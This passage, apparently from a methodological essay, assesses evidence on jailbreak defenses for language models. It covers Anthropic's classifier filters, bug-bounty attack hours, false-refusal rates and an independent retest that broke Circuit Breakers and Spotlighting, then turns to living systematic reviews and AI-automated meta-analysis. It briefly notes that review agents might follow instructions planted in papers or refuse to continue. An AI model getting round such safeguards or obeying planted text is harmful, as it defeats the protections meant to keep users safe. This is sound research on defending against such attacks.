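The evidence on false refusals is better. In December 2025, the production-grade filters flagged 0.05 percent of queries in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals must be lower. The team compares the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but its own table gives 0.073 percent for the last generation, which makes the improvement much smaller. The new filters also use far less computing power, 3.5 percent of what the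 last generation needed.

Cunningham and colleagues thank outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their defense. They don't report the testers' results, so readers can't tell which versions held up or for how long.

News from the summer of 2026 adds little. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a new classifier in Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocks, in over 99 percent of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault doesn't identify it as a Constitutional Classifier, and a test against one known technique can't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who changes methods.

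Almost all of this evidence comes from the developer, Anthropic, which sells the models that the filters protect. Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the questions, built the automated judge and decided what to publish. The bounty hunters were outsiders with money at stake, which is a real safeguard, but they didn't control the scoring or the report. This reliance on the developer lowers every rating by one level. The rating for determined attackers drops another level for imprecision, because the production-grade system has faced few independent campaigns.

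| Outcome | Main evidence | Lowered for | Certainty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on weapons questions, casual attacker | Fall from 86% to less than 5% | Risk of bias | Moderate | Probably reduces it a lot |
| Universal jailbreaks, determined attacker | None in an estimated 1,736 hours | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low | May make them harder to find |
| False refusals | At most 0.05% of real traffic | Risk of bias | Moderate | Probably rare for most users |
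| Computing cost | 3.5% of the last generation's | Risk of bias | Moderate | Probably a small increase |

A stricter rater could rate the certainty of the evidence for the casual attacker as low. The fall from 86 percent comes from the 2025 filters on an older model, and nobody has published the same comparison for the production-grade version. The overlap in choosing thresholds might also count as a second bias problem. On the other hand, the reduction is so large that a badly chosen threshold probably explains little of it, and automated tests represent copied attacks better than other kinds.

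Raters could differ more over determined attackers. One might raise the rating to moderate because Anthropic told the 2025 participants how the system was built and which of their answers had passed, information real attackers wouldn't have. Another might lower it to very low for publication bias, since the paper omits the results of three outside groups that attacked the filters. The second argument seems stronger, because even with their advantages the bounty hunters missed what experts outside the program found. Most of this disagreement would disappear if the three groups published their results, including the hours they spent and how they fared against the same model without filters.

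## Keeping a review up to date

Certainty ratings start going out of date as soon as reviewers publish them, and reviews take a long time to publish. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* cites a 2017 analysis in which 195 reviews took an average of 67 weeks to write and publish. According to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, teams reviewing animal studies expected to finish in a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 months just to submit the manuscript. A 67-week review of jailbreak defenses begun in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues posted their retest of 12 defenses, would not be published until early 2027.

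### A retest that one review missed

Correia and colleagues were quicker. Their review, dated January 27, 2026, covers studies available by August 2025. The retest appeared between those dates, and the review doesn't mention it. The review's catalog therefore still lists very low attack success rates (ASRs) for Circuit Breakers and Spotlighting, although attacks in the retest had broken both defenses.

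A cutoff date is reasonable, because a team that keeps adding papers never finishes. But the bibliography includes a web page dated 2026, so the team was still editing in January. A last search for papers citing the defenses in the catalog would probably have found the retest.

### How a living review works

In 2014, Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review, which reviewers keep updating as new studies appear. The reviewers repeat the search on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and revise the conclusions when triggers defined in the protocol are met. When a search finds nothing important, as most will, they only log the date and the result.

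A credible independent break of a jailbreak defense is an obvious reason to update a review. "Credible" could mean that the attackers had no stake in the defense, that people read the successful responses, and that the report names the exact version attacked. Reviewers should also update the review when a serious adaptive attack fails, because updating only after breaks will make the review more pessimistic than the evidence justifies.

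A new generation of models is another reason to update a review. Reviewers may have to lower a certainty rating even without new studies, because tests of older models are less direct evidence about the models people now use.

The third trigger is the withdrawal of a tested model. Many studies use models that run only on a company's own computers, so outsiders can't test a version again once the company withdraws it. For example, Correia and colleagues' catalog lists a defense that cut the ASR on Claude 2 from 97.9 percent to zero, and another that cut it from 80.9 to 60 percent on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since withdrawn both models. Researchers can try the same defenses on newer models, but they can't learn whether an adaptive attack would have raised the ASR on Claude 2 above zero.

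If the original team saved the model's responses, others can still score them with a better judge. Models with downloadable weights remain testable as long as somebody keeps a copy. Retesting can become a problem even before a company withdraws a model, because the company can move a name like "gpt-4" to a newer version. Several catalog entries identify the model only by that name.

Companies usually announce a model's withdrawal in advance. The announcement is a better trigger for an update than the withdrawal, because reviewers still have time to ask for the most important tests to be rerun and the responses saved. After the withdrawal, reviewers should keep the old result in the review and note that nobody can repeat it.

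Each new set of conclusions needs a version number, a date, a permanent copy and a note on what changed. Otherwise, a company that chose a filter based on version 3 can't tell whether version 4 differs because of a new attack or a corrected typo.

The protocol also needs a rule for when to stop updating the answer to a question. Reviewers could stop when further studies are unlikely to change the answer, or when nobody uses the defense any more. The question of whether a determined attacker can break Circuit Breakers has nearly reached that point, since one more successful attack would add little. It is still worth tracking how much the method helps against casual attackers.

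### Repeated tests of growing data

Each time reviewers update a review and retest the pooled result, they raise the risk of finding an effect by chance. Suppose a defense has no effect, and reviewers test the pooled result at the usual 5 percent significance level each time they add a batch of studies. The risk of at least one false alarm is 5 percent with one test, about 14 percent with five tests at equal intervals, and about 19 percent with ten. If they keep testing forever, a false alarm is practically certain.

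The standard way to limit false positives from repeated testing is to use a stricter significance threshold. Testing at 1.6 percent on each of five occasions keeps the overall risk of a false positive at about 5 percent. Boesen and Gluud's reanalysis of the streptokinase trials uses the same idea. A living review has no fixed number of updates, so a confidence sequence may be a better choice. This is a series of intervals, wider than ordinary confidence intervals, designed to have a 95 percent chance of all containing the true value, however many updates there are.

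These corrections for repeated testing assume that the true effect stays the same, which is doubtful when attackers keep improving. In an invented example, ten tests from one year each give a risk ratio of 0.2, and two equally precise tests from the next year each give 0.9. The pooled ratio is 0.26, so the defense seems to prevent about three quarters of successful jailbreaks, though the latest tests suggest it prevents only a tenth. No such correction would fix this, so reviewers need to show results by date as well as by class of attacker.

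### A meta-analysis that updates itself

AI could make frequent updates take much less work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) made the most complete attempt so far in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of whether people and generative AI perform better together than alone. They preregistered the rules, and AI agents do nearly all of the work on a schedule.

The team started with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. In each cycle, the software collects every paper that cites or is cited by an included paper. By October 26, 2026, this had produced 15,495 records. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A second agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. A table stores the reason for every decision.

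On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which used conventional methods and mostly different studies, had found the same pattern. That is reassuring, but it isn't a test of accuracy, because the two reviews cover different generations of AI.

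The direct checks are small. The team reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages, which it calls a sanity check. An auditing agent running on Claude Fable 5.1, a rival company's model, also checked 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to 10 percent of papers, by the rule of three. For the screening check, a random sample of 30 records would contain only around five eligible papers, because the agent kept about one record in six. That is far too few to show how often the agent misses an eligible paper.

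Three features of AutoAnalysis would need to change for reviews of jailbreak defenses. It excludes preprints, so it would have left out Nasr and colleagues' retest until USENIX Security published it in 2026. It has no stage for rating each study's risk of bias. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe no correction for repeated analyses. This hardly matters for their main results, which have p-values below 0.001, but their finding that teams did better when people and AI divided the labor (p = 0.031) could easily disappear in a later run.

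Many defense papers print the attacks they test, so an agent reading one might refuse to continue or might follow an instruction in the text. Reviewers would have to check for both.

### Screening, extraction and bias ratings

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports results from a two-year program. In title and abstract screening, AI caught 89 to 98 percent of the relevant studies. At the full-text stage it caught at least 99 percent, but correctly rejected only 6 to 22 percent of the irrelevant ones, so people still had to do most of the reading. The data it extracted were 98 to 100 percent accurate and 85 to 98 percent complete. Completeness was lower for studies with non-significant findings, which is worrying because a tool that tends to skip these findings biases the review.

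Rating the risk of bias is harder to automate. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 apply RoB 2 to 50 trials. The model's median kappa was 0.33 with their own human panel and 0.14 with the reviewers who had originally rated the trials. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* summarizes results for older models, and *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (November 2026) covers a newer one, using a different rating tool.

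| Model | Studies rated | Kappa with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 157 trials | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 100 trials | 0.24 |
| o3 | 50 trials | 0.33 and 0.14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 128 observational studies | 0.20 |

These figures look poor, but human raters don't agree well with each other either. Minozzi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.16 among human raters, and Sahu (2026) points out in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* that this makes such ratings an unreliable standard for judging a model.

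That is a fair objection to reading too much into kappa, but it doesn't explain why o3 was so much harsher than people. The model rated 34 percent of the trials as high risk, compared with 22 percent for the panel and 12 percent for the original reviewers. Gandhi and colleagues' error rates imply that the panel agreed with fewer than a third of o3's high-risk ratings. In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) saw the same tendency in four older models, which often answered "no information" when the report contained the evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the four. GPT-5 mini matched the final human rating exactly only 64.5 percent of the time, even though people had already picked out the relevant passages for it. Individual human raters matched it about 90 percent of the time.

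All of this evidence is about older or smaller models than the ones AutoAnalysis uses. Studies of AI reviewers are published with the same delay as other studies. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT that ended in February 2025, but it was published in September 2026. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compares o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 using tests from the spring of 2025, and was published in March 2026. Current models may well do better, but this still has to be measured, preferably on defense studies.

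For now, people could do these ratings. Chintalapati and colleagues say a trained reviewer needs 30 minutes or more per trial. At that rate, two people independently rating 88 defense studies would need about 90 hours in total, and each monthly update would add only a few hours. Searching and screening take more work and are the tasks AI does best, so it makes sense to automate them first.

### What Cochrane allows

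In a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Cochrane and three similar organizations allow reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor. People must oversee the work, and reviewers must disclose in their report any AI that makes or suggests judgments.

More detailed guidance, RAISE, first appeared in 2024, and a new edition came out in March 2026. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng summarizes its advice on all tools built on language models as "proceed with mitigations", meaning that reviewers must either check the output or validate the tool within their own review. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair list screening, data extraction and quality assessment among the tasks that need validation. Cochrane also reproduces advice that AI search agents may help reviewers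 explore a topic but should not be part of the formal search.

There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, against conventional methods in about 15 review updates, and expected results in late 2026. The trial doesn't cover bias ratings. Cochrane will drop a tool if its screening catches fewer than 80 percent of eligible studies, or if the 95 percent confidence interval for that share lies entirely below 95 percent. At the full-text stage, a tool must also reject at least half of the ineligible studies, which the AI in the two-year program would have failed to do.

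One reason Flemyng lists for not using a tool is that all the evidence for its performance comes from its developers. This currently applies to AutoAnalysis, whose team says it needs larger independent audits.

### Who could run the review

Most of the people best equipped to review jailbreak defenses have a stake in what the review concludes. AI companies have the money and the models, but they sell the products being defended. Academic experts have often invented a defense or built their reputations by breaking one. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute are more independent, although they may rely on companies for access to unreleased systems.

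Medicine offers a partial precedent for funding. The Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, helps pay for Cochrane's trial of AI tools and for shared infrastructure that many review teams could use. A foundation or a government could fund a defense review, ideally for several years at a time, because a living review soon goes out of date if it loses its funding. Companies could contribute free access to their models, provided they had no say in the ratings and no right to delay publication.

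Neutral funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal interest in either tool. A defense review could go further than disclosure and bar people from rating any study of a defense that they, their employer or a direct competitor developed. This might exclude many experts, but they could still answer technical questions.

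The same rule should cover the software. If Claude rated a study of Anthropic's filters, or a GPT model rated a study of a rival's, readers would have reason to question the rating. Using models from two companies, as AutoAnalysis does, helps only if their errors differ, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes. People should make the final ratings, at least for studies of defenses built by the model's developer or its rivals.
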